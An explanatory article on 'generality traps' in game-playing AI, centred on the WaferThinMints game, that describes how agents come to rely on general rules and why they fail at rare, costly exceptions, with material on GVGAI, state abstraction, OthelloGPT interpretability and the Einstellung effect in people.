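# Generality traps: how game-playing agents come to rely on general rules, and how games exploit the exceptions

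## What a generality trap is

A generality trap is a game in which a simple rule for playing works in nearly every situation but fails badly in a few. Researchers build such games to study how game-playing programs make decisions, especially whether they work out each situation afresh or rely on habit. The standard example is WaferThinMints, a small arcade game in which the player walks around a grid and eats mints. Each mint earns a point, but after nine the player is full, and the tenth kills it.

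The game WaferThinMints and the term "generality trap" both come from *Deceptive Games* (2018), by Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues. Damien Anderson wrote WaferThinMints as one of a set of games meant to lead programs away from the best way of playing. The name refers to a scene in the Monty Python film *The Meaning of Life*, in which an overfed diner accepts one last mint and explodes.

### The rules and their versions

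The 2018 game has two levels. The first has no exit, so play continues until time runs out or the player eats a tenth mint. The second adds an exit, and stepping into it wins the game immediately. Anderson and colleagues counted a run as "rational" if the program scored nine points and then waited for time to run out on the first level or walked to the exit on the second. They call the food cheese in their list of the game's objects, but the rule is the same.

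A year later, *"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) described a harder version. A waiter wanders around the board and drops mints at random. A green bar on the player's figure grows with every mint and is full at nine. The player now loses 20 points for dying, more than twice what it gains from the nine mints.

The waiter also changes the best strategy. He can box the player in, and he can drop a mint on the player's square, which forces the player to eat it. A player who is already full then dies. The best plan is therefore to leave the mints alone early on, keep out of tight spots, and eat up to nine shortly before time runs out. Timing doesn't matter in this way under the 2018 rules.

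Anderson's doctoral thesis, *General Video Game Playing using Ensemble Decision Systems* (2020), treats all of these as levels of one game, some with a waiter and some with an exit. It lists the 20-point penalty as a property of the mint, without tying it to a particular level. The 2018 paper mentions only the loss of the game.

### How a program plays it

WaferThinMints runs on General Video Game AI (GVGAI), a software framework for small two-dimensional arcade games, which is used in a competition that began in 2014. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) explains that the organisers run submitted programs on games the entrants have never seen, to stop researchers from tailoring a program to one game. Designers write these games as short text files in the Video Game Description Language. Separate parts of each file list the objects, set what happens when two objects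 collide (including any points), and define how the game ends. In WaferThinMints, a collision rule makes the tenth mint deadly.

By 2020 the collection held more than 180 games, according to *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (2020). Researchers still use it. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapted 118 of the games to test language models, and *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (2026) uses the same framework for its experiments.

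An *agent* is a program that observes a game and chooses actions. An *action* is one move, and GVGAI games offer at most six: four directions, a "use" button and doing nothing. The *reward* is the number of points an agent gains or loses after an action. Each of the first nine mints gives a reward of one point.

The *state* is everything about the game at one moment that affects what happens next. In WaferThinMints, that means the positions of the player, the mints and the waiter, the time left, and the number of mints already eaten. Two boards that match square for square are different states if the player has eaten four mints in one and nine in the other.

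A *policy* is an agent's mapping from what it observes to what it does. "If there is a mint on the next square, step onto it" is part of a policy. How good a policy can be depends partly on what the agent can observe. GVGAI agents cannot read the text file with the rules. According to Perez-Liebana and colleagues, they receive the score, the time, the positions of the objects, and the player's own position, health and resources. The program that Bontrager and colleagues trained received only the picture on the screen, so the green bar was its only direct sign of how full the player was. A *cue* is an observable feature, such as the bar, that separates a dangerous case from the ordinary ones.

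Agents also differ in whether they can simulate a move before making it. The simulator is called a *forward model*. *Rolling Horizon NEAT for General Video Game Playing* (2020) defines it as a model that takes a state s_t and an action a and returns a next state s_(t+1). A *planning agent* chooses its moves by simulating sequences of actions with such a model. If the agent has eaten nine mints and is standing beside another, simulating a single step onto that mint shows that the move would lose the game.

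In the competition, however, the agent has only 40 milliseconds to plan each decision. If it takes between 40 and 50 milliseconds, the framework makes the player stand still for that turn, and after 50 the agent is disqualified.

A *learning agent* has no forward model. Its designers train its policy on past play, usually over many games, and the agent then acts on that policy without looking ahead. What it does at the tenth mint depends on what it learned about tenth mints in training. The two kinds of agent overlap, since some planning agents in the competition also learn rules about objects while they play.

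### The definition

Anderson and colleagues observe that both people and programs save effort by generalising. Using a single rule for an object takes less work than figuring out what the object does in every possible context. If touching a creature once killed the player, for example, "keep away from that creature" is a sensible rule. They define a generality trap as a game environment in which such a rule is sensible "but for few critical exceptions".

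In WaferThinMints the rule is "eat mints". Let m be the number of mints eaten so far. Under the 2019 scoring, eating another one brings

- +1 point if m is anything from 0 to 8,
- a loss of 20 points and the end of the game if m is 9.

A *general rule* is one response that an agent applies to many states it treats as alike. For example, an agent that eats whenever it can treats all ten values of m as alike. An *exception* is a state in which following the rule gives a much worse result than another available action. Here the exception is m = 9, where walking away would keep all nine points.

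A generality trap needs both a rule that works most of the time and an exception that does serious harm. If every second mint were poisonous, no reasonable agent would form the rule. If the tenth mint took away only a point or so, an agent that ignored the exception would lose very little, and might even be right not to bother counting.

Later descriptions are looser. Bontrager and colleagues use the term "subverted generalization" and describe the mint as an object whose value changes. Anderson's thesis describes the trap as targeting the assumption that an action taken in a given state will always bring similar rewards. A game can break that assumption with a sudden penalty or with returns that shrink as the agent repeats the action. Shrinking returns fit the 2018 definition poorly, because a slow decline contains no critical exception.

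The phrase "in a given state" matters because eating the fifth mint and eating the tenth are actions in two different states. The rules never change during the game, and the agent's mistake is putting both states in the same class.

### Greed traps and smoothness traps

*Deceptive Games* sets the generality trap beside two others, which work on different shortcuts.

A *greed trap* is a game in which taking an early reward puts a larger later one out of reach. In DeceptiCoins, the player chooses between a path with gold coins close by and a path with more coins further along. A wall closes behind the player as soon as it chooses, and both paths end in a win. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead takes the near coins and finishes with the lower score. It fails because of this short horizon, even if it judges every coin correctly.

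In a *smoothness trap*, the best solution lies among many bad ones, so an agent that samples only some possible futures is likely to miss it. On the first level of DeceptiZelda, for example, the player can go right, pick up a key for one point and leave by a door worth one more, or go up through a corridor of moving spiders to a door worth ten. Most random walks through the corridor end in death. An agent that judges a direction by the average of a few random tries will therefore probably reject the corridor, although a long enough search would find the good route through it.

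On the WaferThinMints levels without a waiter, an agent can avoid the tenth mint by looking one step ahead, and it doesn't have to find a narrow path of good moves among bad ones. Anderson and colleagues therefore expected agents that greedily check the next reward to have little difficulty, and agents that build up rules about objects to have trouble. Distinguishing generality traps from the other traps is useful in practice because the usual remedies for the others, searching deeper and sampling more, don't help an agent that applies its rule without searching.

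A single level can contain more than one trap, though. The exit on the second level of WaferThinMints adds a greed trap, because an agent that prefers a quick win will leave while it could still safely collect more points.

### Why it counts as deception when nothing is hidden

Anderson and colleagues call a game deceptive if its rewards or other features are designed to lead an agent away from the best overall policy. A game can meet this definition without containing any false statement, and they attribute the intention to deceive to the designer, since a game has no intentions. They deliberately excluded games with hidden or noisy information because they wanted to know whether a designer can mislead an agent that has full access to the current state and to a forward model.

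An agent with unlimited computation would not fall into a generality trap. It could go through every possible sequence of actions, weigh each outcome by its probability, and choose the best sequence. The waiter drops his mints in random places, but the agent would know the probabilities and include the odds of being cornered in its calculation. It would not need a general rule about mints, which could fail in exceptional cases.

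Real agents are far from this. With six actions to choose from, there are about 60 million different sequences over ten moves, and the competition allows 40 milliseconds. An agent therefore has to take shortcuts, such as looking less far ahead, sampling, or relying on rules. Each shortcut rests on an assumption about what games are usually like, and a designer who knows the assumption can build a game that violates it. This is why the authors compare their traps to tricks that exploit human cognitive biases.

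The argument needs two qualifications. First, WaferThinMints requires far less than unlimited computation. On the 2018 levels, simulating one step would be enough, so an agent that dies there usually had the computing power it needed but relied on a rule instead of simulating that step.

The second concerns learning agents, for which "nothing is hidden" is only partly true. A planning agent can discover in simulation that the tenth mint is deadly, but a learning agent that has never eaten a tenth mint finds out only by eating one and dying. Anderson and colleagues seem to have seen this as a separate matter, since they listed games whose mechanics an agent must learn as another area of deception they had not explored.

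Bontrager and colleagues, who did test a learning agent on the games, partly closed the gap between planning and learning agents by pointing out that both can query the game only a limited number of times, so neither can examine every future. That seems right but incomplete. For a learning agent, the counterpart of unlimited computation would be unlimited practice, so the trap would exploit a lack of experience with the exception as much as a lack of computing time. Language models are in a different position. In Li and colleagues' set-up, a translator turns a game's rules into plain English and puts them into the prompt, so a model playing WaferThinMints that way would have the fatal rule in its prompt before the first move.

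### Which games belong in the category

Games have not been assigned to trap types consistently. The 2018 paper calls WaferThinMints the only game in its set with a generalization trap and gives DeceptiCoins as an example of a greed trap. Anderson's thesis describes both games as created to feature the generality trap, but the same chapter also lists and introduces DeceptiCoins as a greed trap. The thesis also classifies Invest, a game about spending points now to earn more later, as both a greed trap and a smoothness trap.

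The thesis does not argue for the double listing of DeceptiCoins, but the game's third level could support it. On that level, the player collects coins near a group of piranhas, and if it takes too many, the piranhas block the way to the exit and the player loses. "Collect coins" is then a good rule only up to a certain number of coins, after which following it loses the game, much like "eat mints". The case is weak on the first level, with its fork and closing wall, because every coin there is worth a point whenever the player takes it, and the loss is the missed coins on the other path.

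Some of this shifting was probably unavoidable, because the categories describe an agent's shortcut at least as much as they describe a game. On the piranha level, one agent might lose because it looked only two moves ahead, and another because it had decided early on that coins are good. Anderson and colleagues similarly say that difficulty is well defined only in relation to a particular agent. WaferThinMints is still the clearest example because its level without a waiter or an exit leaves few other reasons for an agent to fail.

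## How general rules make deciding cheaper

The computation needed to look ahead grows quickly with the number of moves. A GVGAI game with six possible moves at each step has about 60 million ten-move sequences. Simulating them all takes about 73 million steps, even if a planning agent simulates the openings they share only once. To finish within the 40 milliseconds that GVGAI allows, the agent would have to simulate each step in about half a nanosecond, which is less than two cycles of a 3-gigahertz processor. An eleventh move multiplies the work by six. If the game has a random element, such as the waiter in WaferThinMints, the agent also has to repeat each sequence many times to estimate its average outcome.

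An agent can reuse an answer it already has instead of working out each decision from scratch. Game-playing programs do this by grouping states into classes, training a neural network, keeping a table of what each object does, or training a network to copy the choices of a search. All four methods save work by ignoring some differences between states, but they don't all ignore the same ones.

### Treating states as alike

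*State abstraction* is the simplest kind of general rule. A function φ (phi) assigns every state to a class, and the agent stores its answers by class instead of by state. Each answer is usually a value, Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting somewhat less than immediate ones.

Without abstraction, the agent needs a separate value for every state. A board with 20 mints, each either eaten or still there, has more than a million arrangements of mints, not counting the player's position. Abstraction reduces the values the agent needs to Q(φ(s), a), one number for each class and action, but the agent can then no longer respond to differences between states in the same class. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore treats the choice of what information to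 discard as the subject's central question.

Suppose that φ keeps only whether there is a mint on the next square. All ten values of m, the number of mints eaten so far, then fall into one class. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, define the reward of a class as a weighted average of the rewards of its states, with weights that add up to one. If the full state (m = 9) has weight p, the average reward for eating a mint under the 2019 scoring is

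(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−20) = 1 − 21p.

The average is positive only if p is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. With equal weights, p is 10% and the average is −1.1 points, so an agent that follows it never eats and gives up nine safe points. If each state is weighted by how often the agent has been in it, and the agent has rarely been full, the average is positive and the agent eats the tenth mint as well. Neither weighting gives the right behaviour, because the agent must act the same way in every state in a class. On the levels without a waiter, two classes, "full" and "not full", would be enough to avoid the mistake.

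Abel and colleagues also worked out how much an agent can lose by merging states that are only roughly alike. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and let γ (gamma), a number below 1, set how much the agent discounts the future. If the best achievable values of merged states never differ by more than ε for any action, the resulting policy loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy. With γ = 0.9, this comes to 200ε, and the highest total any policy could earn is 10. Merging states that differ by 0.001 therefore costs at most 0.2. At a difference of 0.05 the bound reaches 10, and the guarantee is empty.

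The mints are far outside the useful range. The values of eating at m = 8 and at m = 9 differ by at least 21 points, the full width of the game's rewards, so ε is at least 1 after rescaling. The theorem supports merging states with similar values, but a generality trap contains a state whose value is very different from its neighbours' values.

Choosing the classes is also difficult in practice. To merge only states with identical values, an agent often has to solve the game first, which, as Abel and colleagues note, defeats the purpose. In their experiments, approximate versions shrank the tasks while keeping the loss within bounds. These versions need less knowledge, but someone still has to know or guess that the merged states are similar.

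### Letting a network do the grouping

With a neural network, the designer doesn't have to choose the classes. The network takes in a description of the state, such as the picture on the screen, and outputs a value or a preferred action. It stores only its weights, the numbers it uses to multiply and combine its inputs. Every state uses the same weights, so when training adjusts them after one board, the estimates for other boards change too, including boards the agent has never seen. Researchers call this *function approximation*.

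A network with only two weights shows what can go wrong. Suppose it estimates the reward for eating as a straight line, a + b × m, where m is the number of mints already eaten. The best-fitting line through the true rewards for the ten values of m is roughly 4.05 − 1.15m. This estimate is first negative at m = 4, so an agent that trusts it stops after four mints. A straight line cannot stay level for nine steps and then drop, so the penalty for the tenth mint lowers the estimates for several earlier mints too.

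The fit also depends on how often each case appears in training. With a hundred examples of each safe mint and only one of the tenth, the line's estimate for the tenth is about +0.9 points, so the agent would eat it.

A real network has far more weights and can represent a sudden drop, but whether it does depends on its training, and nobody can tell from its weights which states it treats as alike. With a state abstraction, a designer can at least look at φ and see that m is missing.

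General rules may also make deciding easier only within a single game. The well-known network that learned to play Atari games from the screen generalised across the states of Breakout, but Anderson points out that it had to start training again for each new game.

### Keeping a table of what objects do

Some planning agents in GVGAI build up their rules during the game. In *Knowledge-based Fast Evolutionary MCTS for General Video Game Playing*, Perez, Samothrakis and Lucas started from *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that simulates many partly random futures and favours the moves with better average results. The standard version looks ten actions ahead and keeps no information about objects from earlier simulations. In the game Butterflies, an agent that has just caught several butterflies for points therefore has no reason to walk towards another one more than ten moves away.

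Their remedy was a table with one entry for each type of object. Each entry records the number of collisions so far and the average change in score that followed. Simulated collisions count, so the agent can learn about an object without touching it in the real game. If the score has changed by the end of a simulated future, the agent uses that change as the result. If not, it gives credit for collisions with little-known objects, and for moving closer to objects that are unknown or have brought points before.

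In WaferThinMints, the table's average for mints would stay at +1 until a simulation included a tenth mint, however many collisions the agent had counted by then. Like the single class, the average leaves out how full the player is. But an actual change in score takes precedence over the table, so if a simulation reaches the tenth mint, the agent uses the loss of 20 points instead of the average. The table leads the agent across the board towards the mints, and simulation can still stop it just before the tenth.

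The table also ignores the direction of a collision. This is a problem in Sokoban, where the player has to push boxes into holes from the correct side. Perez and colleagues considered recording direction but decided against it, because in most games it would split collisions with the same effect into separate entries, which would take more computation. General rules usually involve this tradeoff, since a distinction that matters in one game wastes computation in many others.

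Each version of the agent ran 250 times, on ten games. The standard search won 21.6% of its games. Adding the table alone brought this to 22.0%, which is no real improvement. A second addition adjusts during play how strongly the simulated moves lean towards or away from nearby objects. It reached 23.6% by itself, and the two together won 49.2%. In Aliens, a version of Space Invaders, the two together raised the win rate from 8% to 100%, although the table alone won only 4%. A likely reason is that knowing which objects are good helps little when the simulated moves are random and seldom reach them.

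*Informed Hybrid Game Tree Search* (Joppen, Moneke and colleagues, 2016) describes a richer table, used by an agent that won a GVGAI competition in 2015. For each pairing of a player type with an object type, the agent learns to predict the effect of a collision from what the player is carrying. Its rules use ranges, such as "with 6 to 10 of this item, the score goes up". If the game lists eaten mints among the items the player carries, such a table could record that another mint is fatal once the player has eaten nine, but only after the agent has seen the effect of a tenth mint, in simulation or in play.

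Even this table separates only two groups of effects for each pairing, besides blocked movement. If the agent finds no range that fits its observations, it goes with the majority, which for ten mints is nine to one in favour of eating.

The simulator is slow, so the agent uses these predictions to discard moves that it expects to have no effect or to lose the game, without simulating them. This saves the most time, but it also makes some mistakes hard to undo. An agent that has wrongly classified an object as deadly will stop simulating collisions with it, and so may never collect the evidence that would correct the error.

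### Copying a search

The remaining method runs a slow search in advance and trains a network to predict the move the search chose or the score it gave for each position. The trained network then produces its prediction in a single pass, without any search. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, used networks in a related way, to narrow down the moves its search had to examine.

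Chess is a purer case. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) mentions a network trained on evaluations from Stockfish, a conventional chess program that searches through future moves. The network itself plays without any external search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes such play as arguably approaching grandmaster level.

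A network trained on Stockfish's scores does not see the lines of play that explain them. Stockfish may have rejected a move because of one reply, five moves later, that works only because a certain pawn is on a certain square. If the network misses the pawn's importance, it will give a similar score to the same position with the pawn on a different square, even though a search would score the two very differently. A search can also spend longer on a difficult position, whereas a single pass through a network takes the same amount of computation every time.

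A high rate of agreement with the search can hide such errors. Suppose a one-step search labels mint positions "eat" or "don't eat", and the player is full in 1% of them. A network that always answers "eat" agrees with the search in 99% of the positions but is wrong whenever the player is full.

### When a rule pays

Whether any of this is a good bargain depends on three quantities. Let c be what the agent saves per decision by not deliberating, p the probability that the decision is an exception, and L the loss from following the rule there. The rule pays on average if

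c > p × L.

All three quantities have to be in the same units. A GVGAI agent gets 40 milliseconds for every move and gains nothing by answering early, so the benefit of a rule is that it leaves time for other simulations. Suppose that examining a mint takes up simulations that could have helped the agent find more mints, which lowers its score by an average of 0.1 points per decision. Suppose also that following the rule at an exception loses 20 points, whereas walking away scores zero. The rule then breaks even when the probability of an exception is p = 0.1 / 20 = 0.005, or one decision in 200.

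If exceptions come up once in 1,000 decisions, the expected loss from following the rule is 0.02 points per decision, and the agent gains a net 0.08 points by not checking for them. If they come up once in 100, the expected loss is 0.2 points, and the rule loses more points than it saves. An agent that eats every mint in WaferThinMints meets the exception on its tenth, so p is 10% and the expected loss is 2 points per mint, twenty times the 0.1 points it would lose by checking.

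The condition assumes that deliberation always catches the exception. If it does so only half the time, it prevents only half of the expected loss, and the break-even point in the example rises from one decision in 200 to one in 100. An agent with poor look-ahead therefore has more reason to rely on rules. In practice, p is hard to estimate, because an agent that has eaten nine mints without harm has no exceptions to estimate it from.

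General rules save effort, and deliberating longer does not always give a better answer. Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein made the best-known case for this in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996). They ran computer simulations of deciding which of two German cities has more inhabitants, using clues such as whether a city is a state capital or has a team in the top football league. Their rule, Take The Best, goes through the clues in order of reliability, decides by the first one that distinguishes the two cities, and ignores the rest. It matched or beat methods that combine all the clues, including multiple regression.

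That result is good evidence for simple rules in environments like the one tested, where every wrong answer carries the same penalty. A rule that fails on a few unusual cities loses only a few questions, so L in the condition above is always small. In a generality trap, p is low but L is large, so a rule's average accuracy is a poor predictor of how well it will do there.

Anderson and colleagues accept the general argument, and describe reliance on assumptions about typical problems as a workable strategy for people and programs alike.

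### What researchers have found inside networks

Researchers can easily check which rule an agent follows when it uses a table, but they have to study the inside of a network to find out. Board games suit this work because the correct answer for every position is known. Researchers want to learn whether a trained network contains many narrow rules, a more general procedure such as search, or some of each.

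Much of the evidence comes from OthelloGPT, a network of about 25 million weights trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then become the player's. Researchers trained the network only on lists of moves from random legal games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board, yet more than 99% of its predictions are legal.

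The network does this partly by keeping track of the board. Researchers test for this with a *probe*, a small separate model trained to read a fact, such as who owns a square, from the network's internal activity. Simple probes had error rates above 20% when trained to detect "black" and "white", but were more than 99% accurate when trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had formed an internal board, with similar features.

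*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal depends on discs across the whole board, not on any simple feature of the previous move. Even so, researchers have found that the network seems to work out what is on its internal board largely with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow rules that each cover a few squares, rather than with a single general procedure.

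Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, give an example from earlier work. One neuron, a single unit of the network, follows roughly this rule: if the opponent has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is right when the move captured discs along that row. But if the opponent captured along a column or diagonal instead, and the player owns B4, C4 and D4 while E4 is empty, the rule marks those three discs wrongly, because it depends only on whether squares are occupied, not on who occupies them. Other neurons can correct such errors later in the network, which helps to explain how a network full of unreliable rules can be so accurate overall.

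To find out how common such neurons are, Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activity using *decision trees*, chains of yes-or-no questions about the board, with at most four questions in a row. In layer 5, one of the later layers, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

Singh and colleagues then tested whether the neurons behave as the trees would predict. For each square, they switched off the neurons associated with one pattern of discs that makes a move there legal, and compared positions containing that pattern with positions where the move was legal for a different reason. They excluded the twelve squares around the centre, where the method worked poorly. On the remaining squares, the network's probability for the legal move fell below 1% of its original level in 7.7% of positions with the pattern and 0.76% of the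 others. The effect is specific to the pattern, as it should be if the rules are real. But in most positions with the pattern, the network still gave the move a fair chance, and they infer that other mechanisms are at work.

The other half of the neurons in layer 5 remain unexplained. Some may follow rules that need more than four questions, which the trees could not express. Others probably take part in computations spread over many neurons. Singh and colleagues cite separate work on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next without following rules of this kind. Narrow rules seem to account for a large share of OthelloGPT's computation, but nobody has shown that they account for all of it.

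OthelloGPT also didn't need to learn search, because its task was to name legal moves, not to win. Chess networks are a better test of whether networks learn to search. A strong chess network could rely on patterns on the board, for example by favouring moves that let a knight attack two pieces at once, or it could work out which moves are likely to follow.

Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine at the time. Leela normally combines a network with a tree search, but they studied the network alone, so any look-ahead they found had to happen inside it. They found that the network represents the best future moves and that, in certain positions, its choice of move depends on those representations. For at least those positions, it had therefore learned more than rules about the current board.

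In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that a chess network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. There were also signs that it analyzed several lines of play. How far it looked ahead varied greatly from position to position, and this ability is weaker than the search in a conventional chess program, which applies the same procedure to every position.

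Evidence from other tasks is similarly mixed. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites work that found planning in networks trained on Sokoban, and other work that found networks doing arithmetic with a collection of heuristics where a general method was available. The paper itself studies Leela and reports a conflict between the network's learned look-ahead and its *priors*, the expectations it formed from its training games. The priors can override the look-ahead, so a network may contain the computation that would reveal an exception and still choose the move that is usually right.

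## Why a good rule fails at the exception

An agent may eat the tenth mint in WaferThinMints for any of three reasons, and its death looks the same in each case. It may lack the cue, with nothing in its observations or memory to show whether the player is full or hungry. It may see the cue, the green bar, but never have learned in training to connect a full bar with dying. Or it may be able to use the cue but act on the rule before checking the cue.

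Each cause needs a different remedy. More practice won't help an agent that cannot tell the two situations apart, but it may help one that doesn't know what the bar means. An agent that acts too early already has the information but needs a reason to look at it.

### An agent without the cue

An agent that sees mints but neither the bar nor its own past can't tell one mint from another, as in a state abstraction that leaves out fullness. Its only option is to eat each mint with some fixed probability q. Suppose the 2019 scoring applies and the game offers exactly ten mints.

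Always eating then scores 9 − 20 = −11, and never eating scores 0. An agent that could count would stop at nine and score 9.

For values of q in between, the agent eats 10q mints on average and would score 10q if they were all safe. With probability q^10 it eats all ten, and the last one brings −20 instead of +1, a difference of 21 points. Its expected score is therefore

10q − 21q^10.

The expected score is highest when q^9 = 1/21, which gives a q of about 0.71 and a score of about 6.4. An agent that randomly skips about three mints in ten does fairly well without knowing how full it is, and dies in about 3% of games. But this result depends on there being only ten mints. With 20 mints, the best q drops to about 0.3 and the expected score to about 5. If the mints never ran out, eating with any fixed probability above zero would eventually kill the agent, so its best option would be not to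 eat at all.

An agent would also have trouble finding the best q from experience. The obvious method is to track the average reward per mint eaten. As with the state abstraction, that average is positive as long as fewer than one in 21 of the mints eaten was fatal. In the ten-mint game, the fatal share stays below that level until q reaches about 0.92. An agent that raises q whenever the average is positive will pass the best value, 0.71, and settle near 0.92, where its expected score is zero, the same as if it ate no mints. The method fails because the average covers all the mints eaten so far, when the agent needs to know how much eating slightly more often would add.

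A higher limit can hide the mistake from anyone who checks only whether the agent gains points. If the player can safely eat L mints and the next one deducts 20 points, always eating scores L − 20, which is positive whenever L is above 20. With a limit of 30, an agent that eats everything scores 10 points and dies every time, while one that stops at the limit scores 30.

Few real agents are quite this limited, because other features of a game can stand in for the missing cue. If the mints always lay in the same places, an agent could memorise a route past nine of them and stop there, with no notion of fullness. To prevent this, Bontrager and colleagues made the waiter scatter mints at random. The bar also moves with the player, so no fixed image marks the moment to stop. The drawback of the randomness is that the waiter can trap and kill an agent that plays well, and training then penalises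 good play.

### A cue that training never ties to the outcome

To an untrained network, the green bar is a few pixels among thousands. The network can learn what the bar means only from games in which the player ate another mint while the bar was full, and such games may be rare.

If an exception comes up with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of meeting it at least once in n tries is

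1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a beginner tosses a coin to decide whether to eat each of ten mints. It can eat the deadly tenth mint only after eating the other nine, which means eating all ten, and that happens in one game out of 1,024. The chance that it has ever eaten a tenth mint is only 9% after 100 games and 62% after 1,000, and reaches 95% after about 3,070. Until the first death, everything it has experienced fits the rule that mints are good. If the game offered 20 mints and the twentieth were the deadly one, the same beginner would eat it about once in a million games.

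An agent may meet the exception in training and still not learn it. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its *loss*, a measure of error averaged over all the examples, and a rare case has little weight in the average. Suppose the network learns to label positions "eat" or "don't eat", and one position in 1,000 is an exception. The usual loss for this task, cross-entropy, penalises a wrong answer more heavily the more confident it is. A network that gives each label a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69. One that ignores the bar and answers "eat" with 99.9% confidence everywhere has a loss of about 0.008. Learning the general rule alone achieves almost 99% of the possible improvement, so training can look finished before the network has learned anything about the bar.

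A heavy penalty can make up for rarity if the network predicts points instead of labels. Many methods square the error, and a network that predicts +1 for the deadly mint is off by 21, or 441 when squared. At one exception in 1,000, that adds 0.44 to the average loss. A network that predicted zero for every mint would have an average loss of about 1.4, so nearly a third of that loss remains after the network learns the general rule. But if the training program first limits every reward to the range from −1 to +1, the exception adds only 0.004. The exception's effect on learning therefore depends on the designer of the training program as well as the designer of the game.

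Training can also tie an outcome to the wrong feature. Bontrager and colleagues found an example in Invest, the game in which a player gives up points and gets more back later. The player invests by walking up to one of three bankers. All five agents they trained learned to invest with the Green Banker, run to a far corner of the board and wait there, although waiting next to the banker would have let them reinvest sooner. The walk took about as long as the banker needed to return, so the points arrived just as the agent reached the corner. Some agents always ran to the top corner and others to the bottom one, which suggests that each had come to associate payment with wherever it happened to be standing when an early one arrived. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which received food whatever they did and developed elaborate rituals, as if their movements had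 produced it.

An agent in WaferThinMints could make a similar mistake, for example by linking the danger to a part of the room. Bontrager and colleagues could not tell whether their agent was using the bar or judging the risk by the number of mints on the board. Judging by the board may work for a while, because it fills up as the game goes on, but it fails when the number of mints there is no longer a good guide to how many the player has eaten.

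Invest also shows how avoidance can preserve an error. Early in training, the agents moved at random, sometimes invested with all three bankers by accident, and scored fairly well. But each investment starts with a loss of points. The agents learned to avoid first the Blue Banker, then the Red and finally the Green, and their scores fell. They went back only to the Green Banker, who turns 3 points into 5 after 30 ticks of the game clock. The Red Banker turns 7 into 15 after 60 ticks and would have earned them the most points overall. The delay probably misled the agents at first, because it makes a return hard to connect with the investment that produced it. Once they stopped visiting the Red Banker, they no longer received the returns that could have corrected the error.

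The same thing can happen with mints. An agent that eats ten in its first game ends up with a negative average and, if it relies on that average, stops eating them. Another 12 safe mints would make the average positive again, but the agent no longer eats any. An agent that overrates mints keeps eating and eventually meets the counterexample, while one that underrates them can keep scoring zero indefinitely. In the harder version, the mints that the waiter forces on a hungry player partly solve this problem, because they earn points whether or not the agent wanted them.

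### Acting on the rule before consulting the cue

Some agents miss an exception they could quickly find because they don't check for it. Bontrager and colleagues describe this risk for Return42, a planning agent from the GVGAI competitions. Return42 starts by simulating moves with the forward model, infers rules about the game from what it observes, and relies on those rules more as play goes on. This is usually efficient, but in WaferThinMints the agent forms its rule from the early mints and relies on it most by the time it reaches the late ones, which it may no longer simulate.

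The most detailed evidence on this kind of failure comes from people. Psychologists call it the *Einstellung effect*, after a German word for a mental set, and it occurs when a familiar solution keeps a person from finding a better one. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes the classic experiment, which Abraham Luchins published in 1942. He asked people to measure out 100 units of water with jugs that held 21, 127 and 3 units. The answer is to fill the largest jug, pour off 21, and pour off 3 twice. After several problems of this type, he asked for 20 units from jugs of 23, 49 and 3. Many people used the same method again, 49 − 23 − 3 − 3, although 23 − 3 gives the answer in one step.

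More than 80% of the participants missed the shorter method. Luchins then set a problem that only the shorter method could solve, and 64% failed it. In a comparison group that had not done the introductory problems, 5% failed it.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?*, extended the idea to chess, where ratings measure skill precisely. They asked strong players to find the shortest win in a position with two solutions: the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that every good player knows, in which White sacrifices the queen to block the enemy king's escape, and a less familiar checkmate in three moves. Players who missed the shorter mate then saw the same position with one black bishop moved to guard a square that the smothered mate needs, so only the three-move mate still worked. A separate group of weaker players saw only this second position.

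| Players (standard deviations above the average rating) | Found the short mate with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (5.5) | 100% | not tested |
| International Masters (5) | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (4) | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters (3) | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (2) | not in the main test | 63% |
| Class B (1) | not in the main test | 13% |
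| Class C (average) | not in the main test | 0% |

The familiar mate lowered the performance of each group of experts below grandmaster to about that of players three standard deviations weaker, whom they would normally beat easily. Each group had only six to eleven players, but a second experiment, with four other positions and 36 different experts, produced a gap of about the same size.

The experts knew enough to find the shorter mate, since all of them found it once the bishop had moved. Those who failed at first had also made an effort, searching for a median of eight or nine seconds after spotting the smothered mate, about as long as those who succeeded. Twelve other experts, who had seen both solutions, guessed that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one, but only 18% and 0% did.

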